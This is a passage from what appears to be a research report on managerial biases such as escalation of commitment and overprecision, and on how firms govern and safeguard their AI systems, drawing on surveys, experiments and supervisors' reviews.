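| Average prevention focus | No clear difference | None detected |

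"High" and "low" here mean one standard deviation above or below the average, and about a sixth of managers would usually fall beyond each point. The result for promotion focus only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it needs repeating. Nickel and colleagues also suggest that managers with a strong prevention focus may escalate after a commission error to make up for the loss. Their figures don't support this, because these managers showed no clear difference between the two mistakes.

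The findings suggest that a manager who missed an earlier technology could be the one who persists with a failing AI project. Suppose an executive once decided against online ordering and watched a rival take the company's customers. The company's AI support agent now keeps issuing refunds to the wrong people, and the security chief wants to withdraw it. An ambitious executive may see withdrawal as repeating that mistake and expect to regret it bitterly. A colleague who once spent millions on software that never worked would more easily imagine regretting the decision to continue. Fear of falling behind can therefore affect whether a firm withdraws an AI system as well as whether it adopts one.

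Some of this may be sensible learning, since an executive who underestimated one technology has reason to doubt their first impression of the next. This doubt becomes a bias when the memory of online ordering outweighs good evidence about this agent. The mistakes in the experiments were also recent and obvious, so a memory from ten years ago may have less influence.

### Good reasons to persist

Some projects deserve more money even after bad results. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov's review of research on management information systems, divides explanations for escalation into rational and irrational ones. One rational reason is that an unfinished project gives the company the option to continue later if the news improves.

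Suppose a company has spent $2 million on an AI agent that still makes too many errors. For another $300,000, it can run a three-month trial with a new model. The trial has a 30 percent chance of success, which would make the agent worth $1.5 million. If it fails, the company will stop work on the agent. The trial is worth 0.3 × $1.5 million − $300,000, or $150,000 on average. The company should therefore pay for the trial even though it will probably fail, and the $2 million already spent shouldn't affect the decision.

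The option to stop is valuable only if the company would use it. If its managers would escalate after a failed trial by spending another $400,000 for nothing, the expected value falls by 0.7 × $400,000, from a gain of $150,000 to a loss of $130,000.

Returns may also arrive late. Staff need time to learn a new system, and a company may have to reorganise its work before the system saves money. What the company learns can also be useful in other projects. These arguments for continuing are often true of AI, so executives can easily use them as excuses to keep funding a failing project.

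Researchers can also mistake good decisions for escalation. Meyer asked 482 people, most with some experience of projects, whether to continue one that had gone over budget, and 64 percent said yes. The project was planned to cost $25 million and return 30 percent, so its benefits should be worth $32.5 million, but its cost had risen to $33.5 million. Meyer treats the project as failing because it would lose money overall, but that calculation includes money the company can't recover. The answer changes when only future costs and the equipment the company could salvage by stopping are counted.

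| Spent so far | Still to spend | Salvage value if stopped | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $28.5 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $10 million | $23.5 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| $15 million | $18.5 million | $7.5 million | $6.5 million |
| $20 million | $13.5 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| $27.5 million | $6 million | $14 million | $12.5 million |

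Continuing is profitable in all five versions of the scenario. If the company could earn 30 percent elsewhere, it should stop in the first three and continue in the last two. Many of the 64 percent may therefore have been right, although they tended to expect benefits that had no basis in the scenario.

A board can use the same calculation to tell patience from escalation. It can ask whether a company with no history in the project would pay for the next stage at today's forecast. It can also check whether managers wrote down in advance what result would lead them to stop, and what happened the last time they got such a result. Managers who are sensibly patient can say what they will learn from funding the next stage. If the promised date keeps moving and managers replace each missed target with a new one, escalation is the more likely explanation.

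Continuing a project may be rational for an executive who would lose their job when it ends, even though the company would be better off stopping. The board would then have to change the executive's incentives, because correcting their thinking would not change the decision.

### Do companies escalate their AI projects?

Two widely quoted figures seem to conflict. BCG found that only 6 percent of executives expected their organisation to pull back on AI investment if it missed its financial goals, while S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that 42 percent of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17 percent the year before.

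The BCG figure describes what executives expect to do about a whole budget. A company could cancel every failing project and spend the money on better ones without cutting that budget. To show escalation, the survey would have needed a question about a particular project with poor prospects. The answers do suggest that many companies have no financial result in mind that would make them spend less, and escalation could go unnoticed at such companies.

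The S&P Global figure mostly concerns projects that companies dropped before putting them into full use. Stopping a pilot is cheap and rarely embarrassing, and trying several ideas and dropping most of them can be a good strategy. So the figure is evidence that companies can stop AI projects, at least early ones, but it doesn't show that they stopped at the right time. Some may have continued for months after the first warning, and others may have made omission errors by giving up on systems that needed a little more work.

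The two figures are compatible, since a company could drop six pilots out of ten and give their budgets to the other four. Neither figure covers systems that already serve customers, so the surveys barely measure escalation where it is more likely. A company has spent more on these systems, and reversing course on them is public.

### Advice from language models

An executive who is unsure whether to stop may ask a language model, which has no career to protect. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave versions of Staw's scenario to o4-mini, an OpenAI model less capable than newer ones, to test whether it would escalate.

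When it made the decision itself, the model did the reverse of Staw's students. It gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million if it had chosen that division, slightly less than if someone else had. As an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division in 500 trials. However, it also supported only 13 percent of plans to move the money elsewhere, so it may have been reluctant to support plans in general rather than good at judging them.

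The model escalated much more in two other situations. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99 percent of trials, compared with 46 percent when one copy decided and the other advised. These figures need checking, because the average allocations reported for the two groups don't match the average for all the trials. In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years, held stock options linked to it and was going through a divorce. It gave that division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. The study had no version without these pressures, and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to invest, so the model may have been portraying the character accurately rather than showing poor judgement.

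Current models may behave differently, but a manager can take the easy precaution of describing the project to the model without mentioning who started it or what that person has at stake.

### Stopping a system already in use

Several remedies for escalation would be easy to apply to a deployed AI system. Meyer lists proposals from earlier researchers, such as replacing the person in charge, protecting managers from dismissal when a project fails, and estimating the cost of withdrawal before the project begins. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Staw, setting minimum targets in advance reduced escalation more than the other methods tested. For an AI support agent, the company could set a maximum rate of wrong refunds and pause the agent if it exceeds that rate.

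The evidence for these remedies is thin. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports a failed replication of Simonson and Staw's finding on holding managers accountable for how they decide. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, found only conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the later ones. The evidence from poker players also suggests that newcomers may quit too early. But when a system could harm customers, a bias towards quitting is safer than a bias towards continuing.

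More monitoring won't necessarily prevent escalation. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found that people responsible for a failing decision did not avoid unwelcome information when searching. The bias seems to arise later, when they judge how much the information matters. An executive may read every incident report and still decide that each one is an exception. A limit set before launch leaves less room to dismiss incidents this way.

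Option value is also a weaker reason to keep a harmful system running than to keep developing it. A company that pauses its support agent can repair it, test it privately and launch it again. The company loses some service in the meantime, but customers are no longer harmed while it learns.

All these experiments concern investment in projects, so they have little bearing on a company's first budget for safeguards, when there are no bad results to explain away. They are more relevant if a test fails shortly before launch, when the company has spent most of the money and the project is nearly finished. They are most relevant to pausing or withdrawing a system already in use. Even then the match is imperfect, because participants had to approve new spending to continue, whereas an AI agent keeps running unless somebody stops it. This difference probably makes persistence easier. Persistence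 need not reduce spending on safeguards, since an executive determined to save a failing agent may pay for extra testing and human review that a more detached executive would consider a waste of money.

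## Optimism bias and overconfidence in managers' forecasts

Executives can misjudge an AI system long before it produces any bad results. Overconfidence can mean several different mistakes, and each affects safeguards differently. An executive with an optimism bias might underestimate the chance of a data leak, or expect an AI support agent to save $1 million a year when the evidence supports $600,000. Executives might also believe that their company is safer than its competitors, which psychologists call comparative optimism. An overprecise executive might predict that a leak would cost between $4 million and $6 million when it could easily cost $1 million or $40 million. Even if overprecise forecasts are right on average, they can leave a company unprepared for losses far above the predicted range.

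### Project forecasts

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people who plan a project usually take an "inside view", thinking through their own plan and neglecting how similar projects have turned out. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then tried to remember other teams at the same stage. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

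Projects can disappoint even when nobody is optimistic. Suppose a company compares ten proposals for AI agents, each really worth $1 million. Its staff estimate the values without bias, but with a standard deviation of $300,000. The company chooses the agent with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about $1.46 million, and the agent will be worth $460,000 less than the company expected. Staff who want funding may also inflate their forecasts on purpose.

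Checking a forecast against the results of similar projects helps in all these cases, so a company can do it without knowing the cause. It works less well for AI agents than for school curricula because the technology changes so quickly that a project from two years ago may have used a much weaker system.

### Comparisons with other people

In the founding study of comparative optimism, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely. Later researchers typically asked people to rate their chances from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). These researchers took a negative average rating for a bad event as proof of optimism, since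 a whole group can't be safer than its own average.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in a critique of Weinstein also titled *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias can give the same answers as optimistic people. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in the UK develop. If everyone knew their own future, the 6 percent who will get cancer would circle +3 and the others would circle −1. The average would be −0.76, which looks like optimism even though nobody has made a mistake. For the ratings to average zero, the 6 percent would have to circle a number near 16.

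A random sample is also more likely to include too few of these unlucky people than too many. Pessimists can also look optimistic because people tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose 5 percent of companies will have a serious AI incident, but executives think the figure is 20 percent. Every company commissions a security review, which raises an alarm at 80 percent of the companies that will have an incident and 20 percent of those that won't. An executive who starts from 20 percent and reasons correctly will estimate the company's own risk at 50 percent after an alarm and about 6 percent otherwise. Only 23 percent of companies receive an alarm, so these estimates average 16 percent. That is lower than the 20 percent the executives assign to a typical company, so the standard method would label them optimists, even though their average estimate is about three times the true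 risk.

If this statistical explanation is right, unbiased people should also look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people never experience those either. Several earlier studies had found this pattern. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. Other psychologists attribute the older results to egocentrism, which is a different error from wishful thinking. In their account, people consider how unlikely an event is for them and forget that it is just as unlikely for everyone else.

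People do rate their own risks as below average, but given these objections, that doesn't show that they underestimate those risks. The standard method is misleading for events that are rare and bad, as serious AI incidents are. If 90 percent of executives said their company was less likely than average to have one, most of them could be right. The same doubt applies to executives' confidence in their own controls. Researchers could settle the matter by asking executives how probable an incident is at their company and then counting the incidents that occur.

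### Ranges that are too narrow

The evidence for overprecision is stronger because researchers can check forecasts against what happened. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), surveyed US finance chiefs every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011 about the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Respondents gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If their estimates were accurate, the actual return would fall between the two figures 80 percent of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so 36 percent of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while past returns would have justified a range of about 42 points.

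The 36 percent figure is less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so the forecasts cover only about 40 outcomes, including the 2008 crash. But even in the calmest quarters, the ranges contained only 59 percent of returns, which is hard to explain by bad luck.

Finance chiefs gave ranges that were too narrow for the returns on their own companies' projects as well as for the stock market, and those who were most overprecise about the market tended to be overprecise about their projects too. This suggests that they aren't overprecise about the market simply because predicting it isn't their job. Companies with more overprecise finance chiefs invested and borrowed more, and investment rose after such a person took the job. Ben-David and colleagues do not claim that overprecision caused this, since a company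 that plans to expand may look for a confident finance chief.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) studied 14,800 forecasts of returns that executives made over 12 years. It found no systematic bias in the expected returns, but the ranges executives gave were far too narrow. Executives can therefore be far too certain of their forecasts without being optimistic.

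### Forecasts of a company's own sales

*The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2019) found that US managers were not optimistic about their own companies' sales growth, but were overconfident in their ability to predict it, even though they knew the subject well. In a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, managers listed five possible growth rates for the next year and gave each a probability. Barrero compared their answers from 2014 to 2019 with the growth that followed. Managers expected growth of 4.0 percent on average, and their companies achieved 5.4 percent. The probabilities they gave implied that their forecasts would typically miss by about 4 percentage points, but they actually missed by about 18.

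The managers also overreacted to recent results. For each extra percentage point of sales growth at the time of the forecast, they overestimated the following year's growth by another 0.2 points. A manager whose sales had just risen 10 percent would overestimate next year's growth by 4 points more than one whose sales had just fallen 10 percent. Both errors were about as large at public companies as at private ones, so weak oversight by shareholders probably doesn't cause them. The finding on overreaction is less certain than the one on overprecision, because research on Italian firms found that managers there react too little to news about their sales.

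Small firms may be different. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) worked with a payments company to survey 6,594 US firms, averaging six employees. The firms predicted their revenue through the company over the next three months, so the researchers could check every forecast. Firms overestimated their revenue by 16 percent on average, and only 18 percent of forecasts came within 10 percent of the actual figure. The firms were also too certain of their forecasts.

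Firm size could explain why these owners were optimistic and Barrero's managers were not. Nearly half of US firms with at least 500 employees have professional sales forecasters, compared with 7 percent of those with fewer than ten. But the smallest firms in Barrero's data were, if anything, slightly pessimistic. The years and the type of forecast also differed, so the contrast is not fully explained. For the large companies that make up most executive surveys, Barrero's results are the better guide.

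Bloom and colleagues also randomly assigned firms to treatments meant to improve their forecasts. Offering up to $400 for an accurate forecast cut average optimism by about three quarters, so many owners could apparently be more realistic when paid to be. Neither training nor asking owners to think through different scenarios first had any effect. Looking at a dashboard of recent revenue made forecasts less optimistic and less overprecise, but the improvement had gone by the next survey. If executives are similar, a workshop on worst cases may achieve little, and a company that wants better judgements about AI risk should show executives its incident records each time they make a decision.

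Managers find out every quarter how wrong their sales forecasts were, but a company with a 5 percent yearly chance of a serious AI incident might wait 20 years for one. If managers are overprecise about sales despite that feedback, they are unlikely to do better on incidents.

### Whether executives expect too much from AI

Executives expect AI to raise productivity far more than it has so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and about as many said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. On average, they reported a productivity gain of 0.29 percent over that period and expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, nearly five times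 as much.

The gap alone is not evidence of bias, because the past effects of a quickly improving technology are a poor guide to its future ones. Many firms had also started using AI only recently. In the UK, the share using it rose from 61 to 71 percent during 2025. The executives' forecast of 1.4 percent over three years is less than half a percent a year, well within the range of economists' estimates cited by Yotzov and colleagues. Those estimates run from at most 0.66 percent over ten years to 1.5 percentage points every year, though they measure productivity in different ways.

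Sixty percent of executives predicted that AI would have no effect on productivity, and another 25 percent predicted a gain below 5 percent. The researchers counted every higher answer as 7.5 percent, so the 12 percent of executives who gave one account for about 60 percent of all the expected gains. Any excessive optimism is probably concentrated in this group. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' ordinary sales forecasts predicted later growth well, but in their charts, companies that had forecast 10 points more growth than others grew only about 5 points more. If forecasts about AI work the same way, the companies with the highest hopes will tend to be the most disappointed, and they are also the ones that see the strongest reason to hurry.

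Expectations are also rising. In the UK, the expected three-year gain rose from 1.5 to 1.9 percent during 2025. Better AI models or the new uses firms found for AI that year could justify the increase, but it could also be an overreaction to exciting news.

Employees expect smaller productivity gains from AI than executives do. In the US, employees expected a gain of 0.9 percent, while executives expected 2.3 percent. Executives may be too optimistic, but employees may know less about their company's plans. Employees also expected AI to add jobs at their firm, while executives expected it to cut them, so employees may have been too optimistic about jobs.

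Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They asked nearly 750 US finance executives how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and used those answers to calculate the change in revenue per worker. The table shows the averages.

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
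|---|---|---|
| Gain executives perceived or expected | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by their answers on revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The lower row comes closest to a measured gain, although it too is based on executives' own estimates, not company accounts. For 2025, executives perceived a gain three times as large as their other answers implied.

Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay. A company may work faster or produce something better this year and earn more from it next year. They point out that the gain executives perceived in 2025 roughly matches the gain implied for 2026 in every sector they studied. This match offers some support for their explanation, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. An executive who wrongly believes that AI raised productivity by 1.8 percent would also expect to earn more from it next year.

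The gap between perceived and implied gains varied with companies' reasons for investing. Among firms that had invested, those that did so mainly to make production more efficient perceived gains about 1.1 points higher than others in 2025, but their answers on revenue and employment implied no extra gain. Firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better had an extra 0.8 points in the implied gain and none in the perceived one. Perceived gains therefore seem to exceed implied gains mostly where AI saves time inside the company. Saved time is hard to verify, and it raises revenue only if the company finds a use for it. The gap could reflect real benefits that have yet to reach revenue, or imagined benefits.

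The executives' figures for 2026 will eventually show whether delay or optimism is the better explanation. If they report an implied gain near 1.8 percent for that year, delay was the better explanation. If the implied gain stays near 0.6 percent while the perceived gain rises to 3 percent, optimism becomes more likely. Until then, the evidence doesn't establish that executives as a group expect too much from AI.

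Executives can be optimistic about AI's benefits without being optimistic about its risks. Optimism about benefits still affects safeguards because, like the fear of missing out, it makes delay look expensive. At a company with $100 million in yearly sales, an executive who expects a 1.8 percent gain will think a three-month wait costs $450,000 in output. One who expects 0.6 percent will put the cost at $150,000. The first executive will be less willing to wait for tests, even if both agree on the chance of a leak.

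### Forecasts made with ChatGPT

Executives increasingly use AI to help them think about the future, and this might make their forecasts worse. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, describe an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, summarises the procedure:

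1. Participants saw a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips and whose shares had risen sharply.
2. Each privately predicted the price one month later.
3. A random half discussed the question with other participants in small groups. The rest consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anyone.
4. Everyone made a new prediction.

Participants who had used ChatGPT raised their predictions by an average of $5.11, while those who had talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second predictions proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users were also more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

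The change in optimism is the most reliable result because participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT. The result on accuracy is much weaker because everyone predicted one price on one date. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the more optimistic group would have looked more accurate. The decimals in the forecasts may mean only that people copied a number from the screen. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no current market data, unlike many of the tools executives have now.

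Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one stock. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue, predict returns that are too high and give ranges that are too narrow. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that rewording the request only modestly reduces the models' overestimation of trends. Newer models may do better, and share prices are unusually hard to predict.

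If the same errors affect advice about AI projects, an executive who tells a language model about three months of smooth trials may become too confident that the full launch will also go smoothly. Based on the findings, Çelebi suggests consulting the AI first and then debating its answer with colleagues. That is sensible, but the experiment had no group that did both.

### How each error changes spending on safeguards

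Optimism about risk has the simplest effect of these errors, since halving the estimated risk halves the safeguard budget in the spending model, but it also has the weakest evidence. The classic studies showing that people think they are safer than others have serious statistical problems, and managers of larger companies were not optimistic about their sales. Individual executives can underestimate a risk, and owners of small firms may do so more often, but forecasters shouldn't assume that most executives do.

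Overprecision is better supported by evidence and is easier to overlook, because an executive's central estimate can be correct. Suppose nine out of ten incidents would cost a company $1 million and the tenth would cost $41 million. The average loss is $5 million, so under the spending model the company should spend $347,000 a year on safeguards. An overprecise executive knows that a typical incident costs $1 million and dismisses anything far from that figure. With a loss of $1 million, the model's best budget is zero. Ignoring the spread lowers the budget here because the rare loss is so much larger than the typical one. If incidents were equally likely to cost $3 million or $7 million, ignoring the spread would leave the average, and so the budget, unchanged.

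Overprecision also makes testing look pointless. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cost the company $4 million, and repairing it before launch would cost $500,000. A test that always finds the flaw costs $100,000. Launching without a test or repair costs $400,000 on average, and repairing the agent without testing costs $500,000. Testing first and repairing the agent only if it is flawed costs $150,000 on average. An executive who treats the expected loss of $400,000 as a known cost thinks a test would reveal nothing new. That executive will launch without testing, which costs the company $250,000 more on average than testing first.

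Overreaction makes spending follow the latest news. If an executive's estimate of the risk fell to half its true value after a few quiet years and rose to double after an incident, the company's budget in the spending model would swing between $173,000 and $520,000. The midpoint is the private optimum, but quiet years are much more common than incidents, so the company would usually spend too little. The cuts would probably fall on safeguards that cost money every year, such as monitoring and human review, more than on software controls the company has already built.

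A successful pilot, like a year without incidents, could make an executive overconfident. If 200 customers use an AI support agent without trouble, the executive may assume that 200,000 will too, even though a fault that affects one customer in a thousand would probably not have appeared yet. Good safeguards make this mistake more likely because they prevent the incidents that would remind the executive why the company pays for them.

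## What safeguards firms have in place

Most figures on companies' AI safeguards come from surveys, and firms that sell advice or software for managing AI sponsor most of those surveys. Supervisors' reviews, compliance checks and company filings cover fewer firms but rely less on what executives report.

### What firms report

In February 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed 500 managers and executives at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Eighty-five percent said their company put speed to market first and managed regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolved. The other 15 percent put exhaustive vetting and full regulatory alignment first. These results may make companies look more reckless than they are, because the question offered no option in between. A company that tests an agent for a month and then releases it to a tenth of its customers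 would have to choose speed, because its testing isn't exhaustive.

Respondents said that 52 percent of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. This must be an estimate, since companies are unlikely to have good records of projects they never approved. Half said that the people in charge of AI governance could themselves stop a revenue-generating project if it failed safety and ethical standards, while 42 percent said only the board or the CEO could. In the second group, the decision may fall to a CEO whose job depends on AI results.

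IBM's 2026 studies had similar results. According to CIO Dive, 77 percent of 2,000 technology executives said AI adoption was outpacing their governance, and two thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. A second IBM survey covered 1,667 executives responsible for AI. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 96 percent of those at companies IBM classified as "high-impact" said they stopped or cut projects that failed to deliver, compared with 46 percent of the others. This is better evidence of escalation than BCG's question about whole budgets because it concerns failing projects, though it covers all failures, not only harmful ones.

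Written policies are nearly universal among large companies, but working controls are much less common. In September 2026, EY published a survey of 202 senior AI decision makers at US public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Nearly all had a formal policy (EconoTimes, *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 2026), yet 26 percent could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems (Neely, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, 2026). A larger survey by EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 business and government leaders about agents in particular (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). The table combines these results with a quarterly survey by the consultancy KPMG (The Datatech Times, *KPMG*, 2026) and a poll by ISACA, a professional association, of more than 3,400 security, audit and risk professionals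 (BriefGlance, *AI Security Lags*).

| Safeguard | Share reporting it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Formal AI policy | 98% | EY, September |
| Power to halt an agent or cut off its access at once | 65% | EY and Oxford Economics |
| Accountability for AI at the level of top executives | 54% | KPMG, third quarter |
| Real-time oversight of most or all agents | 52% | EY and Oxford Economics |
| Governance leaders who can stop a project alone | 50% | EY, February |
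| Human approval of most AI actions | 36% | ISACA |
| Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% | EY and Oxford Economics |

The samples differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The low figure for human approval isn't necessarily a failing, because a company has no reason to approve every harmless action by hand. The last row is more worrying, because 41 percent in the same survey said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Most organisations that had given agents this power therefore lacked full controls over them.

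The figure for halting an agent may be too high. In the ISACA poll, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Senior leaders may assume that a switch exists, while the people who would have to use it may never have tried. But more senior executives aren't always more confident. In EY's spring survey of 975 top executives (2025), 18 percent of CEOs said their organisation had strong controls for fairness and bias, compared with 33 percent of all the executives. The executives who run the controls may be overrating their own work.

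Companies may also have the wrong safeguards. In a second survey later that year, of 975 executives, EY (2025) found that the average organisation had put seven of ten responsible AI measures in place. But only 12 percent of executives answered correctly when asked to match controls to five AI risks, and chief risk officers did no better. EY decided which answers were correct, so some of the answers it marked wrong may reflect reasonable disagreement. If the result is roughly right, a company could spend the privately optimal amount on safeguards and still be poorly protected.

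In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78 percent of 950 business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Insurers are closely supervised, yet 24 percent of them were very confident of passing, only slightly more than in the full sample (Claims Journal, 2026). Supervision may do little to improve AI controls, or executives under supervision may better understand how demanding an audit can be. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that, in the same survey, three quarters of boards had approved major AI investments but 48 percent had set no expectations for AI governance.

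### Losses that companies report

In EY's second 2025 survey, 99 percent of organisations reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64 percent had lost more than $1 million. The average loss was about $4.4 million. Every company in the survey had revenue above $1 billion, so the average loss was at most 0.44 percent of yearly sales. The most common problems were breaches of AI regulations, setbacks to sustainability goals and biased outputs. A missed sustainability goal is much less serious than a data leak, so the survey doesn't show that nearly every large company has had a serious AI incident.

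The February survey asked about a narrower kind of harm, leaks of sensitive data caused by employees using unauthorised AI tools. Forty-five percent of the technology executives said their organisation had a confirmed or suspected leak of this kind in the past year. Some of the suspected leaks may not have happened, but other leaks will have gone unnoticed.

Losses alone don't prove that a company spends too little on safeguards, because even a company that spends the amount that is best for itself still runs some risk. To show underinvestment, EY would have had to ask how much preventing the losses would have cost. The $4.4 million also excludes any losses to customers and employees.

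### Whether controls are improving

The best way to tell whether controls are increasing would be to ask the same survey question every quarter, as KPMG could. Its third-quarter result on executive accountability for AI, 54 percent worldwide and 64 percent in the UK, can't show a trend on its own. Accountability is also one of the cheapest safeguards, since a company can make an executive accountable for AI without testing or monitoring anything. In a separate KPMG survey from February 2026, only 24 percent of more than 1,750 leaders said they had built risk management into their strategy and the whole life of their technology.

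Spending on governance seems to be growing. Kelly (2026) reports in *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* that UK firms are investing sharply more in governance and security as adoption rises. In a 2025 survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 98 percent of organisations planned to raise their governance budgets, by an average of 24 percent (*Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY*, 2025).

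A company can increase its governance budget and still spend less on each AI agent. The 2,000 executives IBM surveyed expected to use 38 percent more agents by the following year. If a company's governance budget grew by 24 percent and its number of agents by 38 percent, spending per agent would fall by about 10 percent. The two figures come from different companies and years, and some safeguards, such as a tool that logs every agent's actions, cost little more for ten agents than for one. But agents are also gaining powers, so each one may need more protection.

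### Why slow reviews and weak protection exist together

Many executives, however, complain that safeguards hold AI back. In mid-2026, OneTrust and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior decision makers at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. EconoTimes reports that 96 percent said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. In IBM's survey of AI leaders, 75 percent said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action. Baumann and colleagues, who ran the EU field experiment, argue that firms may invest too little in AI. Even Australia's banking and insurance supervisor, APRA (2026), warns that companies may put themselves at a strategic disadvantage if they fail to embrace AI.

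These complaints and EY's September survey, in which 47 percent said their organisation had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment, could both be accurate. Both questions were about whether something had happened at least once, and at a company with many projects even uncommon events can easily happen once. Suppose a company runs 30 AI projects a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of being slowed by governance and a 2 percent chance of skipping it. The chance that at least one project is slowed is then 96 percent, and the chance that at least one skips the process is about 45 percent.

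The true rates could be much higher, and the projects that skip review are probably not typical. Competitive pressure is strongest on urgent projects. In a Trend Micro study of 3,700 decision makers, 67 percent had felt pressured to approve AI projects despite security concerns, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026).

Slow reviews can also weaken protection. In an earlier OneTrust survey, 44 percent of respondents complained that reviews came late in development, 37 percent complained about manual checks, and the same share complained about approval bottlenecks (Channel Insider's *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance*). Faults found in a late review are expensive to fix, and little time remains before launch. In the 2026 OneTrust survey, 33 percent of respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes did not arrive quickly enough.

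For example, suppose a full review takes eight weeks and finds 80 percent of serious faults, but 30 percent of projects skip it. The company would then find 56 percent of its serious faults. If a two-week review found only 70 percent of them but just 5 percent of projects skipped it, the company would find 66.5 percent. The shorter review would protect customers better because fewer projects would skip it. In the spending model, a faster review lowers the full price of safeguards, so the company should want more of them.

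Much review work also produces documents, which prevent harm only if they change the system. A company can classify an agent as high-risk, for example, and still launch it without the access limits that the label should require. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that risk classification and impact assessments were the most common governance activities in the 2026 OneTrust survey. Forty percent of respondents said their organisation encouraged the use of agents while its governance and controls were still developing.

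Formal reviews seem to find real problems. Neely reports from EY's September survey that 92 percent of organisations that put deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells such reviews, and companies may order them mainly for systems they already distrust. Even so, a company that skips a review to save a few weeks probably gives up useful information.

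### What financial supervisors found

Financial supervisors can demand documents, which makes their reviews more reliable than surveys. The most detailed review is *Beware the gap* (2024), by Australia's securities regulator, ASIC. ASIC collected data on 624 uses of AI that directly or indirectly affected consumers, at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms as of December 2023. It examined the firms' policies and risk procedures, asked what risks they had identified for each use, and met 12 of the firms in June 2024. It did not test the AI systems.

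ASIC compared how much AI each firm used with how mature its governance was.

| AI use | Governance | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Mature | 8 |
| Significant | Weak | 2 |
| Limited | Mature | 4 |
| Limited | Little specific to AI | 9 |

Only two of the 23 firms in the review had governance that clearly lagged their AI use. Both were relatively small, and neither used generative AI. The eight firms with significant use and mature governance had 18 of the 22 generative AI uses already in operation. Most firms were also cautious, using AI to help staff rather than to make decisions on its own. This is evidence against the idea that companies generally adopt the newest technology without safeguards. But the review predates the spread of AI agents, and it covers only one regulated industry, so it is weak evidence about retailers or software companies.

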